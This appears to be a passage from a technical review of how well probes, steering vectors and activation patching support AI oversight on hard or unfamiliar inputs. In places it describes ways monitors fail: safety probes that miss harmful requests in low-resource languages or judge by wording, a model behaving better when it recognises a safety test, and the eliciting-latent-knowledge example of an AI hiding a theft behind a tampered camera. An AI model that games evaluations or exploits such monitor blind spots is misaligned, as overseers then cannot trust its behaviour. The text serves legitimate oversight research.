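Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared harmful requests in English with harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training. For each language, they took the difference in means between harmful and safe prompts. They then calculated how much of the English difference, r_en, appears in the other language's difference, r_ℓ:

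retained component = 100% × (r_en·r_ℓ) / (r_en·r_en)

If r_en = (4, 2) and r_ℓ = (1, 3), the retained component is (4 + 6)/(16 + 4), or 50%. The measure depends on length as well as direction:

| r_ℓ | Retained component | Cosine similarity with r_en |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 50% | 0.71 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 10% | 1.00 |
| (−1, 2) | 0% | 0.00 |

In the second row, harmful and safe prompts differ in exactly the same direction as in English, but by a tenth as much. If the other variation between prompts were also a tenth as large, a probe trained on English would rank these prompts as accurately as it ranks English ones. A low retained component therefore doesn't by itself show that a probe will fail.

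At layer 16, Oppong and colleagues found that 11 of 12 combinations of language and model retained less than 10% of the English projection, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, which retained 27.3% (4.73 compared with 17.32 for English). Its cosine similarity with English was 0.46, so the Swahili difference was about 59% as long as the English one. In most of the other cases the cosine was close to zero, so retention was low mainly because of the direction of the difference, not its length.

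These figures are for literal translations, which native speakers corrected. The same speakers wrote culturally adapted versions that kept the harmful intent but used more natural local phrasing. Adaptation raised the Swahili result in Llama only from 27.3% to 27.7%. In each language, the directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

That similarity is less informative than it looks, because both directions are calculated by subtracting the same mean for safe prompts. Some adaptations were also slight. In one Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changed. The study therefore shows that literal translation was enough to lose most of the English direction, but it is a weak test of the added effect of cultural differences.

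The safe prompts in English and in the African languages came from different datasets, so some of the measured difference between harmful and safe prompts may reflect topic or style. The models also split Amharic into many small tokens, which may distort its activations. Because Oppong and colleagues trained probes only on English, they can't tell whether the models represent harm in a different direction in the African languages or don't represent it at all.

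### Possible causes of failed transfer

Shared wording probably explains part of Singh's result, since the Hinglish kept the Hindi grammar and many of the Hindi words. It can't explain all transfer between languages, because grammar probes trained on English had some success on Japanese and Chinese.

Pretraining data may matter more. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models align their languages better than models optimised for Arabic. Their results mostly fit this, although transfer was much worse for Ministral than for the other multilingual models. The study covered only six models, which also differ in size and architecture.

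Another possible cause is the layer the probe reads. Datta and colleagues used the final layer, where the model is about to choose its next word and activations may depend heavily on the language. Most of Singh's best probes read layers 12 to 19, near the middle of the model. As with the probes that failed on negated statements, accuracy on the source cases is a poor guide to which layer to use.

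Activations for one language may differ from those for another by a constant vector d. The scores of a linear probe with weights w then all shift by w·d, which can make its threshold wrong but doesn't change its AUROC within the new language. Subtracting each language's mean activation removes the shift and needs no labels.

Recentring can introduce a new error, however, if the languages have different shares of right answers. On the questions about capitals, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 86% of the time in English and 31% in Urdu. Suppose that right answers lie at 1 and wrong ones at −1 in both languages, so a boundary at 0 would work perfectly:

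| | Mean | Right answers after recentring | Wrong answers after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.28 | −1.72 |
| Urdu | −0.38 | 1.38 | −0.62 |

The midpoint for English is now −0.72. Wrong Urdu answers lie just above it, so the English probe classifies all of them as right.

A shift in the features between languages can't explain the result for SILMA. Alansari and colleagues removed any such shift by rescaling every feature separately in each language, and the English-trained detector still failed on Arabic.

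The model may encode truth along different directions in different languages. Datta and colleagues describe an extreme case in which right and wrong answers swap sides between English and Urdu. But a complete swap would give an AUROC near 0, and their English-trained detectors averaged 0.52 in Urdu, which is close to chance.

Ahmad and colleagues provide the best evidence of rotation. They measured a model's verdict on each claim as its score for the token "true" minus its score for "false". This difference is a linear function of the final activation, so it works like a probe that stays the same in every language. For Arabic claims, the verdict of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.523, while a probe fitted to its Arabic activations reached 0.871.

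They then moved each language's activations to the English mean and rotated them to match the English versions of the same claims as closely as possible. In a simplified version of their example, the model scores a claim by its first coordinate:

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its mean (5, 5) | After a quarter turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
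| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

Before the correction, true and false Arabic claims both score 4 or 6. Afterwards they score 2 and −2, as in English.

In the real model, correcting up to three layers raised the AUROC for Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. Across all eight models, the method closed 75% of the average gap between English and the other languages. Rotation alone achieved 74% of the full improvement and the shift alone achieved 43%, so their effects overlap. The shift can affect the ranking here because the corrected activations pass through further non-linear layers.

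Ahmad and colleagues fitted the correction without truth labels, using 750 claims in both languages, although they did use labels to choose the layers. An overseer might adapt an English probe to another language in the same way. But the method requires matched versions of each claim, and a hard case usually has no easy version with the same content.

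## Steering vectors and patched states on unfamiliar inputs

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Steering and patching also test whether changing the activations changes the output, but they can fail on unfamiliar inputs where a probe still works.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Suppose a model refuses to answer whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above 0.5, and no later layer uses the second coordinate.

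| Question about | Activation | Response | After adding (0, 3) | After adding (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented place | (1, 1) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| An invented place | (−1, 1) | Makes up an answer | Makes up an answer | Refuses |
| A real place | (0, −1) | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| A real place | (−2, −1) | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

The second coordinate perfectly separates invented places from real ones, but adding to it has no effect. Adding to the first coordinate makes the model refuse every question, including those it could have answered, even though that coordinate's AUROC is only 0.75.

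Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding the difference-in-means direction made the model refuse less often and invent more. A direction built from the output weights of typical refusal words steered the model towards refusing but was a weak detector. Tilting a detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction worked better, raising refusals on plausible-sounding invented facts from 13% to 60%, with one mistaken refusal in 55 questions about real things.

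A single direction can both predict a behaviour and change it. Galeone and colleagues built a direction from the output weights. It predicted whether the model would wrap its output in code formatting, and adding it removed the formatting every time. A difference-in-means direction for the same behaviour was almost perpendicular to it.

The layer where probes work best may also be a poor place to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. In one of them, probes worked best at the last of 28 layers, but adding a "joy" direction there affected the text no more than adding a random direction. Wang and colleagues report an effect 26 times as large at other layers, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the measured probability of joy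 by 0.15, compared with 0.02 at the last layer. The interval around the 0.15 estimate just includes zero.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on two Gemma models. Methods such as difference in means were best at detecting concepts, but prompting was best for steering the models.

### Why steering often fails to correct errors

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters along directions that helped predict wrong trivia answers. None of the six strengths they tried turned a wrong answer into a right one. They suggest that the directions may only correlate with errors, or that changing one position at one layer is too weak. The first premise may also have failed, because a general direction for "correct" can't supply an answer the model doesn't know.

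In medical triage, the model's input contains the relevant information. In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazardous cases in a set of 400 patient cases. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Strong steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid four of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, steering corrected five missed hazards, while a random direction corrected seven.

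The probe's score probably overstates how well the model's activations represented hazard. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was written by the doctor or came from a real patient would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

### Steering under changed prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and opinions.

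For each question, they measured the model's tendency towards the target behaviour as

m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues added the steering vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted m against the multiplier and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call the steerability. If m is −1, 0.5 and 2 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1.5, so each extra unit of the vector multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 4.5.

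An average slope can hide questions on which the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1, which looks like a modest success. In several of the 40 sets, the vector pushed nearly half of the questions the wrong way.

Part of this variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues balanced the data used to build the vectors, so that the target answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No" where those were the options. The vectors still worked better for some letters and words than for others. Balancing keeps the letter out of the average difference, but the model can still respond more to steering towards one letter than towards the other.

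They then built vectors on ordinary prompts and applied them where the user's message told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. In a harder test, they built vectors under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that encouraged the behaviour, and applied them where the user's message discouraged it. They also did the reverse.

Across the question sets, the rank correlation between steerability on the original prompts and on the changed ones was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, so behaviours that steered well before the change tended to steer well after it. But rank correlation does not measure the size of the effect, and it would be perfect even if every slope fell by half. The slopes did fall on average, especially for Qwen.

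Vectors also carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although the correlations were weak. This is inconvenient for an overseer, who would most want to steer the model where it has started to behave differently. Tan and colleagues also changed the prompt only mildly, adding an instruction but keeping the same kind of question, so their results don't cover a move from easy questions to hard ones.

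### Predicting whether a vector will work

Steerability was similar in the two models (a rank correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts), so it seems to depend more on the behaviour and the examples than on the model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, later found that steering is more reliable when the differences in activations between paired examples point in similar directions. Seven prompt styles gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't mean one of them is wrong.

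Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / (total variance of positive cases + total variance of negative cases)

Across six models and 38 datasets, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76, and it was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The ratio needs only the source cases, so an overseer could calculate it before using a vector.

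But a confound can raise the ratio, so a worse set of source cases can have a higher SNR. In the two-dimensional example at the start of the report, the true source cases were at (2, 1) and (2, 3), and the false ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squared distance between the means is 8 and the variances add up to 2, so the SNR is 4. If the true cases had been no more familiar than the false ones, at (2, 1) and (2, −1), the squared distance would be 4 and the SNR only 2.

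Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability on held-out questions from the same datasets, where a confound still helps. In their simulation, the SNR closely tracked how well the vector matched the true direction, but the simulated noise was unrelated to the labels, so it could not include confounds. A high SNR is therefore little evidence that a vector will work on a different kind of case, though a low SNR is a good reason to reject the vector.

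*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) considers the later stages of the model instead. It measures how well a concept aligns with the model's output, and this measure correlates with the effect of steering at about 0.51 after controlling for the layer. Some concepts are present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering them with a difference-in-means vector has no effect.

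### Steering in another language

Rahbar's grammar directions could steer a model in other languages, but grammatical errors are a narrow target. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm, which languages express in different ways. For each figure of speech and source language, they subtracted the mean activation for literal image captions from the mean for figurative sentences. They added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it processed a literal caption in the target language, then had it continue the text.

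In 408 comparisons covering four models and six languages, the average share of continuations with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. There were statistically significant increases in 233 comparisons and decreases in six. The share rose by 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

A good source language was not always a good target. With Qwen3-8B, directions from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but directions from other languages lowered the rate in Bengali by an average of 0.6. Directions from German raised the rate in other languages by an average of 6.7 points, and directions from other languages raised the rate in German by 19.4. Part of the gap between Bengali and German as sources arises because each average excludes the source language itself. The average for Bengali therefore includes German, a responsive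 target, while the average for German includes Bengali, an unresponsive one. If every source worked equally well, this difference alone would put Bengali about four points ahead of German, compared with the 12 points observed.

How well steering works in a target language seems to depend partly on what the model can already write in that language. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for figurative Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced it 20.8% of the time and Ministral 61.1%. Ministral also responded better to steering in Bengali.

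How well a source language's direction works may depend on how much it shares with the directions from other languages. Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from all the languages except the target, and the average matched or beat the target language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. Removing this shared part from the target's own direction weakened steering in all 24.

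The shared part may include more than "metaphor" or "irony". Figurative sentences also differ from image captions in genre, and directions for other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended one. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets, and the average gains remained positive.

Ivanova (2026) found in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that refusal directions taken from English transfer more widely than those taken from languages with little safety training.

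### Moving a word between translation prompts

Patching can test more precisely what two languages share. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, moved single concepts between translation prompts. With the word "book", the procedure is:

1. Give the model five examples of German words translated into Italian, then the German word for "book".
2. Record the activation at the last token of that word, at a chosen layer and every later one.
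3. Give the model a different prompt, with five French words translated into Chinese, then the French word for "lemon".
4. Overwrite the activations at the last token of the French word with the recorded ones.
5. Let the model continue, and note which concept it names and in which language.

If the model writes the Chinese word for "book", the concept came from the first prompt and the language from the second. This usually happened in Llama 2 7B when the patch started anywhere in the first half of its 32 layers.

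Dumas and colleagues also patched the last token of the whole prompt, one layer at a time:

| Layer patched | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| Later layers | "Book" in Italian |

The model encodes the output language at that position several layers before it encodes the concept. A patch in the middle layers therefore changes the language but not the concept. An overseer who patched a state at the wrong layer could similarly transfer the wrong property.

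These results still allow two explanations. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might store "book in German" as a single unit and have a route from German to Chinese. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the recorded activations for one concept over several pairs of languages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, the average is

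z_C + (average of the z_ℓ)

and the concept survives intact. If the two can't be separated, the average should be a muddle. In fact, the average made the right Chinese word *more* likely than a single recorded activation did. Averaging over different example words while keeping the languages fixed brought no such gain. The main result also held in larger and newer models.

In *When Meanings Meet* (January 2026), Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues repeated the procedure on 26 checkpoints from the training of EuroLLM-1.7B. They used 256 pairs of nouns and checked the whole output word instead of its first token. For most pairs of languages, patched translations were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or more accurate, from early in training. The shared representation therefore doesn't seem to be a late addition to separate representations for each language.

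They also read the outputs by hand and found that some of the gains came from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model translated it as "avocado". Other languages have separate words for the two meanings, so the averaged activation carried only the intended one, and with patching the model wrote "attorney". For the least common words, patching did worse than ordinary translation from French and Spanish. An overseer might face a similar problem, since a shared representation is most likely to be poor in unfamiliar cases.

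Translating a noun is very different from judging whether a large program is safe. The noun's meaning is represented at one known token, the model has seen the word many times, and anyone with a dictionary can check the translation. A judgement about a program may depend on thousands of tokens and a long chain of reasoning, and there may be no single activation that contains it. If there is no easy version of the case to copy from, an overseer could average activations over many honest answers to cancel out what each answer is about. But the average would also keep everything the answers had in common besides honesty, such as being short or easy.

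### Repairing an answer with a probe's own reading

An overseer might avoid that problem by taking the answer from the hard case itself. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested this on a task whose prompts supply all the necessary information. Each prompt listed eight pairs of words, such as "baker: sweep" and "pilot: paint", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the pairs. They drew new pairs every time, so the model couldn't answer from memory.

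On questions the model got wrong, a linear probe trained to read the correct word from the activation at the end of the question was right about 32% of the time on average across 14 models. Picking one of the eight listed words at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The activations often contained the correct answer when the model didn't give it, but the probe still got most of these questions wrong.

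To detect errors, Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe disagreed with the model. Across 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. Its AUROC was only 0.025 higher than that of another simple measure, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible answers, and this difference could be due to chance.

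They then froze the probes of six models and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. Under each change, the probe's score kept its advantage over the model's confidence in all six models, and the advantage averaged 0.100. When they combined two changes, one model's probe did worse than that model's confidence. These figures are all differences, so the probe could keep its advantage even if both measures became less accurate.

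The repair uses the probe's reading to choose a steering vector for each question. If the model answers "paint" but the probe reads "sweep", the repair takes the average training activation for "sweep", subtracts the average for "paint", and adds the scaled result to the current activation. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. The repair doesn't use the correct answer to the question, although fitting the probe and calculating the averages required labels.

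Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B went from 32.3% to 75.2%, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was already at 89.0%, gained less than one point. Random directions of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of the errors. The repair also made some right answers wrong where the probe was mistaken. For every thousand questions, it corrected about 210 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's wrong answers and changed about 115 of its right answers to wrong ones.

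Steering towards the *correct* answer shows how much steering could achieve with a perfect probe. It corrected nearly all errors in most of the models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The chosen layer evidently has little effect on that model's output, so a more accurate probe wouldn't help much.

This may have worked when Roy and colleagues corrected nothing because the model had the answer in its prompt and each vector pointed towards a particular word instead of towards "correct" in general. The method therefore requires a list of possible answers, each with labelled examples. Even a small complication, a later instruction that replaced one of the pairs, reduced the probe's accuracy on the model's errors almost to the level of guessing.

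Ravulapalli and colleagues tested error detection on changed inputs, but tested the repair only on the kind of prompt used to fit the probe. Whether the repair also works on changed inputs is still unknown.

### Steering in safety evaluations

Steering can also help evaluators test models before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can look for a direction that separates test-like prompts from realistic ones, subtract it during a test and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the model's system card, a report on its safety testing, suppressing such directions made misaligned behaviour somewhat more common in some tests.

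That result has at least two explanations. The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, or the steering may have weakened something else, such as its caution. Test prompts often contain contrived moral dilemmas, so the difference between test-like and realistic prompts may reflect the presence of an ethical problem as well as the presence of a test. If the model mentions being tested less often, that doesn't show which explanation is right, because the vector may suppress the remark without changing what the model has recognised.

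Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. Vectors for attention to ethics or general caution would be a stricter comparison. Evaluators should also report results for each scenario, since a vector that lowers awareness of testing on average may raise it in some cases. They would need to repeat the checks during long tests, because the effect of steering can change during a conversation.

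The most direct validation would use a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known fault. Researchers could train one model to misbehave only when it does not classify its input as a test, and another to behave well everywhere. Subtracting the steering vector during an obvious test should bring out the fault in the first model and leave the second model's behavior unchanged. The tests would have to differ from the prompts used to build the vector, or success would show only that the vector works on familiar prompts.

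## When the easy labels fit truth and something else equally well

Labels can rule out a feature only if it differs from them on at least one case. In the two-dimensional example at the start of the report, familiarity matched truth only partly, so a better method of fitting would have removed it. If a rival feature matches truth on every source case, no fitting method can tell the two apart using the labels alone, and more cases of the same kind won't help.

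### A reporter that gives the answer people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to end well. Many plans are too complicated for them to follow, so they might approve one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, even though the video doesn't show it.

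Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report such facts. An obvious first attempt adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

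- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and answers from that.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

The translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same training loss. If a thief then steals the diamond behind a tampered camera and we ask whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better than the translator does.

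This argument shows only that training could produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases and reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. A linear probe is also far simpler than the reporters they consider, and it couldn't compute by itself what a person would conclude from a video. But it wouldn't need to if the model already represented what people would believe, as a model trained on human writing probably does.

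Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 if the diamond is in place and −1 if it isn't, and its second is 3 if a person would believe the diamond is in place and −3 if not.

| Case | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: diamond in place | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Easy: obvious theft | (−1, −3) | −1 | −3 | −10 |
| Hard: theft behind a tampered camera | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 8 |

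All three directions classify the easy cases correctly. The difference in means points along (1, 3), and so does logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights. Both put most of the weight on human belief because it varies more in the activations, so they classify the hidden theft as safe. Researchers call a feature that stands out in the activations salient.

Easy labels may also match the model's own opinion of which answers are right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases where a model misjudged whether an answer was right. When the model was confident in its misjudgement, probe directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked wrong answers it endorsed above right answers it rejected. Such a probe gives an overseer little information beyond what they could get by asking the model.

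### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels can favour the wrong feature, an overseer might try to do without them. In their 2022 paper on latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe to contrast pairs using only logical consistency. Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the version of a question ending in "yes", and p⁻ the probability that it gives to the version ending in "no". After subtracting the mean of each group of activations, CCS adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

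(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises low confidence.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
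| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so an overseer can fit the probe directly on questions that nobody can answer. But the first two rows have the same loss, so CCS doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end with higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels. They also outline a way to choose without labels, using compound statements.

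Averaged over five models and ten question sets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for prompting the models for an answer and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero on every question. Burns and colleagues had expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features would be so consistent, but all of these properties are. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute these outputs from a real model's activations, or that training would find such a probe.

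Their experiments show that training can find such features. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompts containing a film review followed by the answer "positive" or "negative". They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review. CCS and two other label-free methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews as positive or negative. Many of the CCS runs instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

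This is more surprising than it looks, because the added word appears in both halves of a contrast pair and should cancel out. A linear probe can detect the word only if it changes the difference between the activations for the "positive" and "negative" versions, which it evidently did.

In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the last word matched the word in Alice's sentence.

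A third test, on classifying texts by topic, gave Alice's opinions only in earlier examples. In those examples, she answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers about companies, although the runs differed only in their random starting weights. The other label-free methods were mostly right.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. In the film reviews, Alice's opinion was random, so it often differed from the labels, and a probe that tracked her opinion would have fitted the labels badly. Labels can therefore rule out a rival feature if the source cases include some where the two differ.

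Stricter logical requirements probably wouldn't rule out Alice's beliefs, because a character's beliefs can obey the same rules as the model's knowledge. Predicting text from the internet also requires a model to represent what many different people believe. Collin Burns has suggested that a model has only a few truth-like features, so an overseer could check each one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

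Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a broader notion of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels for a whole dataset that maximises

α · Σ log P(label i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the pretrained model's probability, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others. Contradictions include marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. The search starts with a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it. Wen and colleagues then finetune the model on the labels.

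ICM matched training on gold labels for judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions. It was 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators, so coherence can bring out knowledge that people lack.

But ICM did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems. They asked the model which poem was better without telling it that they preferred the one that mentioned the sun. Labelling by mentions of the sun would have been coherent, but nothing in the task suggested it. ICM finds a concept that the model readily associates with the task, which may not be the one the overseer has in mind.

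### Tests with more realistic rivals

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods and methods that learn from easy labels. The easy source cases were the comparisons of two numbers described earlier. The label-free methods included CCS; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which contrast pairs differ most; and bootstrapped prompting, which gives the model its own earlier answers as examples.

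They also tried two possible improvements. In the first, they trained a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss on hard cases and the ordinary loss on easy labels. In the second, they used an ensemble that took a weighted vote among 128 or 256 directions. The weights were based either on how well the directions agreed with one another or on their AUROC on the easy cases.

Canavan and colleagues tested how salient features other than truth affect the accuracy of methods. The first task, using Llama 3.1 8B, was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school mathematics problem. They made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured it, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

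On statements by politicians, every method except the PCA ensembles followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The probe fitted on number comparisons also did this. Its source labels were correct, but number comparisons never put truth and politics in conflict. An 8-billion-parameter model may also lack the information needed to determine whether many of the statements are true, in which case the first premise would fail.

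A similar test used online comments and a prompt about whether each one was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

**Imbalanced training sets.** An overseer looking for sabotage will mostly have examples of harmless work. The earlier algebra for contrast pairs shows why that is a problem. The difference within a pair was (t − f) + 2su, where s is 1 if the positive ending is correct and −1 if it isn't. If a share r of the claims is correct, the mean difference is (t − f) + 2(2r − 1)u, and subtracting it leaves

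2(s − (2r − 1))u

At r = 1, the subtraction removes truth along with the word effect. At r = 0.99, the few incorrect claims still stand out, but the variance due to truth is only about 4% of its value in a balanced set, so a method that looks for the most prominent variation will probably find something other than truth.

CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the mathematics solutions in the training set were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with a balanced set. The algebra doesn't predict this result, and it surprised Canavan and colleagues.

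They also trained on sequences of ten computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe. No method trained on these sequences had an AUROC above 0.75 at detecting malicious ones. The number-comparison probe wasn't trained on them, so the imbalance couldn't affect its AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model or 0.67 on the smaller one.

The commands contained another confound. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A perfect detector of that model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.79 without recognising anything malicious, so all these figures may be too high.

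**Impossible tasks.** On a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, CCS partly separated the statements by dataset. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematical statements well but was overconfident about the political ones. A probe trained with labels, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim, did well on both, but this method requires someone to mark in advance which questions have no answer.

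The ensembles and the combined training helped on only some tests. PCA ensembles did best at judging politicians' accuracy, but one that was weighted by the easy labels ranked the mathematics poorly when it was mixed with politics. Weighting directions by how much they agree with each other can strengthen whatever most of them share, which may be the salient rival rather than truth. Weighting them by the easy labels excludes a rival only if that rival does badly on the easy cases.

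Canavan and colleagues also tried the method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to remove distracting features. It did not appreciably improve results on the problems that included the professor's opinion.

### Harmful requests and their wording

A probe for harmful requests can easily score high by relying on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on data like its training data but recognised only 0.5% and 0.4% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

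That probe's harmful source prompts came from a set of forbidden questions and its harmless ones from a set of instructions, so it may have learned partly to tell questions from instructions. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also usually more than 95% accurate on the source datasets.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept their structure, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe classified only 20.6% of the altered prompts from one dataset as harmless. It classified 96.0% correctly when they reworded the same prompts. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions that used alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

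Each of the two collections contained only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them depends entirely on the threshold. A probe that classified nearly every prompt as harmless might still have given harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones. The results on the altered prompts are stronger evidence that the probes responded to wording.

### Probes that might do the sum themselves

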